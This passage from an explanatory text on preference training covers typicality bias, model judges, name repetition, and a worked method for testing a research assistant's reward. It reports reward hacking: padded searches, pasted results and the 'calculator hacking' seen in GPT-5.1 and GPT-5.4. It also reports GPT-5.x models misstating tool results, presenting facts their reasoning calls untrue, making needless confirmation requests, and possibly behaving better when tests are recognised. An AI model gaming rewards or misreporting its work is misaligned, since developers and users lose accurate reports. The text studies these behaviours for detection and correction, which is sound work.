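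The first version also produced gibberish. On the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so high values mean improbable text. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the team thinks the reward model may not score them reliably. They therefore brought back the reference model as a filter, giving the bonus only to responses above a certain reference probability and applying the usual KL penalty to the rest. This reduced the distance between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29 per cent on Llama-2-7B and by 41 per cent on OPT-1.3B. Because the distance is measured against the reward model, it would not reveal a bias that the reward model had learned from its raters.

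### How much variety the raters cost

Supervised training and preference training both narrow a model's output. Zhang and colleagues had Tulu-3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems at each stage of its training. They scored diversity as 100 per cent minus the average similarity in meaning between poems. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised training and to 10.8 per cent after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

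So about 70 per cent of the loss of variety came before preference training. Typicality bias may explain much of the later halving, but supervised training reduced variety more in this case. Supervised training need not be harmful, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models start out too varied for their task, and that supervised training can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

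Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. A narrowed model gives its most likely answer to either request, but the most likely answer to the second is a list of several jokes. On creative writing, the method raised diversity scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After DPO, Tulu-3 kept about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity with this prompt and 24 per cent without it.

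People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One text per request | A list of texts | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list brought nearly all of the gain in diversity for jokes, but the probabilities accounted for most of the gain for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

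*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a less favourable result for Zhang's original prompt. It tested GPT-4o on simple questions with many correct answers, allowing up to 100 answers to each. A plain request for all the answers covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities, while Zhang's prompt covered 77.6 per cent. The two tests measure different things, since listing known answers is easier than inventing new stories. In any case, the prompt does not change the policy or its reward, so users who ask an ordinary question still get the narrow range of answers.

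### Do model judges share the taste?

A developer might replace the raters with a model judge. Judges have a reputation for preferring their own writing. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that a judge prefers text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A judge can usually predict its own answers easily, so this preference looks like favouritism. Hiding the author's name from the judge would therefore not help. Wataoka and colleagues also found that judges scored predictable text higher than people did, so a judge could be more biased than the raters it replaces.

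Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training creates this preference. They used checkpoints from each stage of training for two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each checkpoint wrote short stories on ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They asked each checkpoint which story in a pair was better, recorded the probability it gave to each story, and averaged over both orders of presentation.

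After training, the models wrote more predictable stories. When scored by a base model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24 to 25 per cent less. The models' judging hardly changed, and no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. These estimates are rough because there were only ten prompts, and growth of about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most.

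For Zhang's human raters, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that, near an even choice, the probability of choosing an answer rises by about 14 percentage points for each unit of average log-probability. Before any training, the OLMo-2 judges were more likely to choose the predictable story, by 5 to 7 points per unit. The Zephyr judges were less likely to choose it, by 2 to 8 points. For six of the seven judges, the data are also compatible with no preference. Only the general size of the effects is comparable between the two studies, because they used different texts and different models to measure predictability.

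On these numbers, small judges prefer familiar text less strongly than human raters do, while Wataoka's finding suggests the opposite. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Wataoka and colleagues studied finished judges, while Nik Khah and Bahreini studied what each stage of training adds. The later experiment also did not show any judge stories from its own model family, where a preference for predictable text would matter most if a developer used one family as both policy and judge. It did not test reward models trained on human choices either, and these learn the raters' bias directly.

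When asked which story was more creative, the trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. All the judges passed this check when asked which story was better. A developer who tries to counter typicality bias by telling a small judge to reward creativity may therefore end up rewarding nonsense.

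Familiar facts can mislead a judge as well as familiar phrasing. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, describe a "familiar knowledge bias", in which a judge prefers well-known content to an answer that does what the instruction asks. Imagine a prompt that asks for a new ending to "The early bird", about coffee. A judge with this bias would choose "catches the worm". (This example is made up.) The team tested judges on pairs in which the familiar answer was wrong:

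| Judge | Correct, familiar knowledge | Correct, all six biases tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| AutoJ-13B, a model trained to judge | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 91.7% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX with OffsetBias data | 58.3% | 77.5% |

The strongest judge had little trouble, while some weaker ones did worse than chance. The last row shows the effect of adding 8,504 training pairs in which the bad answer had an attractive style. The reward model improved overall but got worse at resisting familiar knowledge, from 22 correct out of 24 to 14. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only 12 different examples, each shown in both orders, but they suggest that correcting one bias can leave another untouched or make it worse.

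### Rewarding a model's confidence

Some rewards can be computed without raters or judges. The cross-model score described earlier rewards tokens to which a second model assigns high probability. A developer can also use the probability that a model assigns to its own answer as a reward, on the theory that a confident answer is more likely to be right.

In the sharpening formula, this means keeping $\alpha$ and dropping $q$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. The reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70 of them and 0.4 on the other 30, because a common error is more familiar there. Its overall accuracy is 54 per cent. With $\alpha/\beta$ at 4, accuracy rises from 60 to 88 per cent on the 70 questions and falls from 40 to 12 per cent on the other 30, so overall accuracy rises to 65 per cent.

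The reward has raised the model's average accuracy, but it has also made the model repeat common errors more consistently. It contains no information about which answers are true, so whether it helps depends entirely on how often the most probable answer is correct. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would see an 11-point improvement and miss that the model has almost stopped giving correct but uncommon answers.

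If the reward uses the policy's current confidence instead of the fixed reference model's, the danger is greater, because the reward for the favoured answer grows as training makes that answer more probable. The quantity to maximise is then the average of $\alpha \log \pi - \beta(\log \pi - \log p_{\text{ref}})$, and for $\alpha$ below $\beta$ the best policy is

$$\pi^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\beta-\alpha)}$$

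When $\alpha$ is 0.8 times $\beta$, the exponent is already 5. Once $\alpha$ reaches $\beta$, the best policy always gives the most probable answer. With a fixed reference model, no finite weight causes complete collapse.

### The same names everywhere

A rater who sees one story about a woman called Elara has no reason to mark it down. The repetition shows only across thousands of stories, so a reward computed for one answer at a time cannot measure it. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, help from a language model could raise people's ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike.

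Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, counted names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Their measure is the chance that two randomly chosen characters have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With ordinary prompts the average was 7.3 per cent, about what one would get if each model chose among 14 equally common names. When given a list of forbidden names, the models stopped using those names but began to repeat others, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half.

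A method called speculative naming worked much better. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes several sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program then gives less weight to sets whose names have appeared often. The method lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4 per cent. The placeholders and the request for several sets accounted for most of the improvement, reducing repetition by 89 per cent on their own.

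Mozo Quesada and colleagues give typicality bias as one cause of such repetition, but it doesn't explain the names well. Elara is far more common in stories by language models than in human writing, whereas a bias towards typical web text alone should have favoured names like Sarah. They also mention that Hamilton and Mimno traced one recurring pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used for one open model's later training. This suggests that, at least in this case, the pattern came from the texts developers chose for training, though preference training could still have amplified it.

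### When models learn from model-written text

Developers train new language models on text from the web, some of which was written by earlier models. If a model learned only from the output of the sharpened policy above, it would start with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. The same preference training would then raise the probability of the more common answer to 0.99996. Human text slows this down considerably. If nine-tenths of the new training text still has the original 60/40 split, the next policy gives the more common answer 93 per cent of the time, and further rounds settle at about 94 per cent.

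These calculations use invented numbers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues mention the loop but do not measure it. Zhang and colleagues have evidence on one step, in which models learned from mathematics questions that another model had written. They trained three small models on sets of 1,000 questions and tested them on three sets of problems. Average accuracy was 32.8 per cent before this training. It fell to 30.6 per cent after training on questions written one at a time, and rose to 37.5 per cent after training on questions from the best version of verbalized sampling. The variety of model-written text therefore seems to matter as well as its quantity, though this experiment did not use text from the web.

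### The case for familiar text

Text often becomes familiar because it works well. Readers understand a standard explanation quickly, and they are less likely to misread a safety instruction that uses the usual phrase. Nik Khah and Bahreini give some evidence that predictability and quality are linked. They tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr without making them worse, and did not find a reliable way to do it.

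Asking for an improbable story, with an instruction like the one in verbalized sampling, did not make the stories less predictable. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes rare tokens more likely, made them less predictable but also damaged them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, vanished centuries ago. The two authors rated four of these higher-temperature stories alongside ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. The higher-temperature stories got 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, and the ordinary ones all got 5. The two authors also compared ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Across both tests, they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs.

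There were only eight pairs, and four were deliberately extreme. But if raters mark down improbable text because it often makes no sense, part of Zhang's $\alpha$ belongs in $q$, and removing all of $\alpha$ from the reward would remove a useful signal. Xiao's first experiment also shows that a model can produce gibberish when nothing steers it towards ordinary language.

More variety need not mean more errors, however. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, Zhang and colleagues got more varied responses, and nearly all were still correct. The defence of familiar answers is strongest where one clear answer serves everyone, and weaker for stories or open questions, where repeating the same answer adds nothing.

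### Correcting a bias in the training data

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several corrections to training itself. To promote variety, DivPO selects good but rare answers for the model to learn from, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise together with usefulness. Another approach is to estimate the raters' bias and keep it from reaching the policy.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) do this in *BA-DPO*, which stands for bias-adjusted direct preference optimisation. In ordinary DPO, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 depends only on a difference $u$, which measures how much training has raised the policy's relative probability of answer 1 over answer 2, multiplied by $\beta$. BA-DPO adds a term for an attribute that the developer names in advance, such as length:

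$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+\theta(\delta_1-\delta_2))}}$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and $\theta$ is the rater's bias towards it. Training fits $\theta$ and the policy together. If $\theta$ is 0.8 and $u$ is still zero, a win for a long answer over a short one gets a weight of 0.31 in the update instead of 0.5, because the rater's bias already explains part of it, while a win for the short answer gets 0.69. After training, the developer discards $\theta$ and keeps the policy.

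Ferrara and colleagues tested this by adding signatures to answers and simulating raters who favoured certain names. They also tested it with real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. The table shows results for the version with one $\theta$ per attribute, shared by all raters.

| Measure | Reference model | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of signing with a woman's name, 0.5-billion model | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
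| The same, 8-billion model | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Tokens per answer, 0.5-billion model | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Tokens per answer, 8-billion model | 310 | 378 | 344 |

The method removed most of the planted bias and about half of the added length. For the signatures, the team could remove the names before a judge scored the answers, and quality was about the same as with DPO. No one knows the right target for length, because a longer answer is sometimes better. R-DPO, an older method built only for length, removed more of the added length but made the policy's implicit reward favour short answers. At its published strength, R-DPO produced very short answers with more formatting than DPO's, much as the lists of forbidden names had led models to repeat other names.

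The team did not test familiarity as an attribute. The method also accepts attributes that vary by degree, so in principle a developer could measure familiarity as the average log-probability under the reference model. If the method worked perfectly, the exponent would fall from $1+\alpha/\beta$ to 1, and the two equally good answers would keep their shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The trained model would still favour the reference model's habits, which Xiao and colleagues object to.

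A more basic difficulty is that ratings alone are not enough to tell whether raters share a bias or the attribute really makes answers better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that both explanations fit the same choices equally well. By default, their method treats the whole shared preference as bias and removes it. For familiarity, that would also remove the part of the preference that reflects clear, coherent writing. They suggest distinguishing the two explanations with a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased. Such raters can feasibly be found for names in a signature, but it is hard to see who would be unbiased about familiar prose.

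## Testing and correcting a reward

Suppose a developer trains a research assistant on a reward with three terms:

$$R = C + 0.1\,n + 0.5\,S$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of searches, up to ten. $S$ is the F1 overlap between the reply and the closest of the five web extracts that a search engine returns for the question. The search bonus is meant to encourage research, and the overlap term is meant to keep replies close to published sources. This reward and all the numbers given for it below are invented. The developer can test it in six steps, the first of which requires no training.

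### Step 1: Score the cheapest behaviour by hand

The developer first asks how a lazy person would earn the most reward. Such a person would probably type the question into the search box ten times and paste in the first result. The developer then guesses how accurate this and a few other behaviours would be, and calculates the mean reward of each.

| Behaviour | Correct | Searches | Overlap | Reward |
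|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful research | 80% | 3 | 0.4 | 1.30 |
| Careful research padded with repeated searches | 60% | 10 | 0.4 | 1.80 |
| Ten identical searches and a pasted result | 35% | 10 | 1.0 | 1.85 |
| Answer from memory | 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

Pasting scores 0.55 higher than careful research. It loses 0.45 on correctness but gains 0.70 from the searches and 0.30 from the overlap. Without the search bonus, careful research would score higher, at 1.00 to 0.85. Without the overlap term, pasting would still score higher, at 1.35 to 1.10, so the search bonus is the more urgent problem.

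The guesses don't need to be accurate. Even if the pasted result were never correct, it would earn 1.50, which is still more than careful research would earn. But this step only covers behaviours the developer thinks of, and few people would have listed using a browser as a calculator.

### Step 2: Train briefly on each term alone

Training can find behaviours that the developer did not imagine, and it can do so quickly. In a small open testbed, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 school mathematics problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer inside a pair of tags. The researcher tried three rewards, with one run each:

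| Reward | Answers with correct tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right number anywhere in the text | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both, weighted 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The format-only reward destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy. The researcher argues that this happened because once almost every answer has the tags, all answers earn the same reward and no signal is left to protect accuracy. That may be why accuracy never recovered, but it had already dropped to 0.060 after 20 steps. A reward for tags never measures accuracy, so nothing opposed the fall even at the start.

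Both measures improved when the two rewards were combined, so training on one term alone doesn't predict the effect of the whole reward. It shows what the model learns from that term on questions where the other terms score the answers equally.

Side effects can also differ between models. When the researcher rewarded the right number wherever it appeared in the text, the small model dropped the tags, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters used them more often (0.230 before, 0.398 after). Developers should run this test on the model they plan to train.

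Training the research assistant for 100 steps on the search bonus alone would push it towards ten searches and show how it reaches that number. It might change one word in each query, which would defeat a simple check for repeats. Training on the overlap term alone would probably produce copied replies, and perhaps behaviour nobody had listed, such as including a website's cookie notice in a reply.

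The run on correctness alone also sets the accuracy that the full reward has to beat. If correctness alone reaches 70 per cent and the full reward reaches 68, the developer has no reason to keep the two extra terms.

### Step 3: Keep one measure out of training

The developer also needs a measure of the target that no training update uses and that does not share the reward's mistakes. In another run on the testbed, the program read the answer only from inside the tags, so a correct number elsewhere earned nothing. The model's score on this reward rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of answers with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. The program could therefore read more of the answers, which may explain the higher score without a large gain in mathematics.

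A separate judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the final answer wherever it appeared in the text. It had agreed with the researcher's labels on 48 of 50 answers, and both disagreements turned out to be the researcher's mistakes. On 50 new problems, accuracy as measured by the judge was 0.46 before training and 0.48 after, a difference of one problem.

The result can also depend on how the model picks its tokens during the test. One run based the reward on the last number in the text, the rule that had agreed best with the judge. Accuracy by this rule rose from 0.265 to 0.325 when the model sampled its tokens at random, as in training, but accuracy according to the judge fell from 0.46 to 0.32 when the model always took the most probable token. With 50 problems and a single run, that fall could be due to chance, but the developer should still test with the settings that users will get.

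For the research assistant, the measure could be accuracy on 1,000 questions that never appear in training. A model judge would mark the answers, and people would check a sample of its marks. If accuracy is near 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. With 100 questions it would be 9 points, too wide to detect most problems. The developer should use this set to pick the best saved version and a second set for the final report.

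### Step 4: Log what the model does

The reward should never be the only curve on the screen. A log of the research assistant's training might look like this:

| Training step | Reward | Held-out accuracy | Searches | Repeated searches | No final answer | Words per reply | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 60% | 2.0 | 4% | 1% | 60 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 68% | 3.5 | 8% | 1% | 75 | 0.40 |
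| 200 | 1.56 | 64% | 6.0 | 31% | 4% | 120 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 1.80 | 50% | 9.0 | 62% | 15% | 190 | 0.75 |

The last column measures variety. It gives the average overlap between eight replies to the same question, so a higher number means less variety.

Training looks healthy up to step 100. Between steps 100 and 200, the reward rises by another 0.29, but the developer can see the source of the gain only by logging each term separately. The search term adds 0.25 and the overlap term adds 0.06, while the correctness term falls by 0.02.

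Held-out accuracy falls by 4 points over the same period, which is close to what chance alone could produce with 1,000 questions. The share of repeated searches almost quadruples, which is a much clearer warning. By step 300, 15 per cent of replies contain no final answer, a mild form of what happened to the chemistry model that used up its budget on tool calls.

Length is harder to interpret, because a more thorough reply is also longer. It is informative mainly when read together with the last column. If replies get longer and more alike, the model is probably copying or has settled on a template.

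### Step 5: Set the stopping rule in advance

At step 200, a developer who is pleased with the rising reward could dismiss the 4 points as noise and carry on. A rule written before training makes that harder. For this run, the developer could decide to stop if any of these conditions holds:

- Held-out accuracy is at least 5 points below its best reading.
- More than 20 per cent of searches are repeats.
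- More than 3 per cent of replies have no final answer.

The developer then goes back to the saved version with the best accuracy. In the log above, the second and third conditions stop the run at step 200, and the developer keeps the version from step 100.

The limit of 5 points allows for luck in the best reading. Suppose accuracy stays the same and the developer measures it ten times, each time on 1,000 fresh questions. The best of the ten readings will be about 2 points too high, so an ordinary reading will look about 2 points worse than the best. A limit of 3 points would therefore often stop a run whose accuracy had not fallen.

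The reward rises by 0.29, 0.29 and 0.24 over the three periods. Because the gains shrink only in the third, a rule that waits for them to shrink, as the early-stopping theory suggests, could stop training too late.

### Step 6: Audit the model on realistic traffic

Every training question for the research assistant calls for research, but real users also say thank you, ask for sums and change the subject. The developer can take 20,000 past conversations, remove the last reply from each, have the new model write a replacement, and audit the new replies. The audit might reveal that the assistant runs a search before answering "thanks", or that it shows the same calculator hacking as GPT-5.1. The first five steps would miss both problems because none of the training questions is a greeting or a sum.

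OpenAI described a large-scale version of this audit in June 2026 and called it deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues randomly sample user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and have the new model write the next reply, leaving the current model's earlier replies in place.

An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team adds any new kinds to its list, writes a grading prompt for each, and then freezes the prompts. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate of that behaviour. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the two rates.

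With this method, nobody has to guess which prompts will cause trouble. The simulated conversations also don't look like tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and 99 to 100 per cent of standard evaluations.

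The forecasts are often useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases would typically correspond to about 7 or 15 real ones. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used it to replay GPT-5.4 conversations.

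### What the replay found and what it missed

In retrospect, the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This was a fairly easy test, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the releases studied. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a harder test. The team revised them after the model's release but froze them before looking at the real rates. The table shows four of the 20 kinds of behaviour, in cases per 100,000 replies.

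| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts the model's reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. It predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but the behaviour tripled. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.2.

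To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 on replays of its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference must come from the simulation, such as its software or tools. The rest of the error comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking.

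Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software they used for the replay and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected it, but they do not explain why it affected the forecast for calculator hacking so badly. The forecast for misstated tool results was almost exact, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that misuse of a tool disappears when the simulated tool behaves differently.

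Seeing a model misbehave in a replay is good evidence that it can do so, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is rare. A developer who saw the forecast of 1.7 might have decided that calculator hacking was nearly solved and moved on. The simulation was closer than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and was no better on average. It did better on large changes and was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

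The developer of the research assistant can use the same check that exposed the error. They replay the current model on its own conversations and compare the result with the logs. If the logs show 30 pointless searches per 1,000 replies and the replay shows 3, they need to fix the simulation before relying on its forecasts.

Sample size also limits how rare a behaviour the test can detect. With 20,000 replays, the developer has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 15 times per 100,000 replies. The chance falls to 29 per cent if the behaviour occurs 1.7 times per 100,000. OpenAI's simulations are much larger, but it does not expect them to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

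Replaying an agent is harder because its tools can change things, and an unreleased model should not delete real files during a test. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell the real ending of a conversation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 per cent when the simulator had none of these resources.

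A developer without private logs can use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate to real use. But calculator hacking is one of the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, and the errors for those six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats may therefore be good enough to find such behaviour, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

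### When the reward is a learned model

Hand scoring works for the research assistant because its reward is a formula. Nobody can calculate a reward model's score by hand, so the developer has to probe the model with examples. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because both share any side effects of rewriting.

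Each feature had 100 such pairs, and three people judged each pair. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of the people. A developer needs both numbers because the model and the people could each prefer jargon in 50 of the 100 pairs, giving them the same skew, and still disagree on every pair.

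On average, four public reward models preferred the longer version in 60 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 34 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 48 and 21 per cent. Both the models and the people strongly preferred lists. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs.

Part of this probably comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. Better-informed answers may contain more technical terms, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms instead of the knowledge.

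To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs for each feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
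|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, and for vagueness those people were three of the authors. The method may have done slight harm for flattery and lists, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. In the altered pairs, the version with the feature is never the better answer, so training on them pushes the model against the feature even when its preference was already right.

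A developer should therefore measure the skew first and correct only the features that the reward model scores more highly than people do. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed after the correction, so it seems to do little harm to general performance. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected models, so the correction's effect on a chatbot's writing is unknown. BA-DPO estimates the raters' bias at a later stage, while the policy trains.

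The same kind of test works for the overlap term in the research assistant's reward. The developer writes the same facts twice, once in the wording of a typical web page and once in plain words. If overlap is 0.8 for the first version and 0.3 for the second, the first version's reward is 0.25 higher because of style alone.

### Four corrections compared

Once tests show that a reward term does harm, the developer can apply it only to correct answers, cap it, base it on what each call contributes, or remove it. The table shows the reward that the four behaviours from step 1 would receive.

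| Reward | Careful research | Padded research | Pasted result | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.30 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Both bonuses only if correct | 1.20 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Search bonus for the first search only | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Search bonus replaced by contribution | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Correctness alone | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Giving the bonuses only for correct answers is easy to program and makes the pasted result unattractive. It also stops the bonuses from influencing the model on questions where every answer is wrong. But padded research still earns more on average than careful research, although it is right only 60 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns 2.2 with ten searches and 1.5 with three, so padding earns more as long as its accuracy stays above 55 per cent. The correction also means that the model earns nothing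 for trying a search on questions it can't yet answer, where a bonus might have helped it learn. And it increases the gain from any trick that gets a wrong answer past the checker, because the bonuses now depend on passing that check.

A cap on the number of rewarded searches favours careful research, but the developer has to choose the number. A cap of one gives the model no incentive to make the five searches that a hard question may need. A cap can also encourage token searches, where the model earns 0.1 by looking something up before every reply, even to sums and greetings. GRPO can magnify even that small reward.

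Rewarding search for how much it contributes to accuracy comes closest to what the developer wants. In a simple version, the fixed reference model first answers each training question eight times without searching. If it is right six times, a correct answer that used search gets a bonus of 0.25 and a wrong one loses 0.75. If it is never right, a correct answer that used search gets a bonus of 1. The figures in the table are based on a reference model that is right half the time on average. For 5,000 training questions, the developer has to generate 40,000 extra answers, but only once.

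This version still gives the same reward for three useful searches as for three useful ones and seven repeats. To value each search separately, the developer would have to remove its results, let the model finish the answer several times, and compare the success rate with that of attempts that keep all the results. With eight attempts per set, an answer with three searches would need 32 extra attempts, eight with all the results and eight with each search removed. The estimates would still be very noisy, because when the chance of success is about one half, the difference between two sets of eight has a standard error of 0.25, which is larger than the effect of most searches. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 200 attempts per set.

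If two searches return the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero even though the model needed one of them. The comparison also has to use a fixed model, because if the developer measures the policy's own accuracy without search, the policy can raise its bonus by getting worse at answering from memory. Proof-of-Use avoids most of the computation by testing whether the model's verdict on the evidence changes, but a changed verdict does not show that the search improved the answer.

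Removing both terms requires no extra computation and leaves the developer with only one number to manage. But a model that rarely searches may then never learn to search, as happened to the Llama model in *R1-Searcher*. The reward also no longer discourages useless searches.

The corrections can be combined. If the developer removes the overlap term and gives the 0.1 bonus only for the first search in a correct answer, the four behaviours earn 0.88, 0.66, 0.39 and 0.50. Careful research clearly earns the most, and little of its reward comes from the bonus. The developer could use this reward until the model searches regularly, then drop the bonus and log the overlap without rewarding it. Each change produces a new reward with its own easiest way to score well, so the developer has to begin again at step 1.
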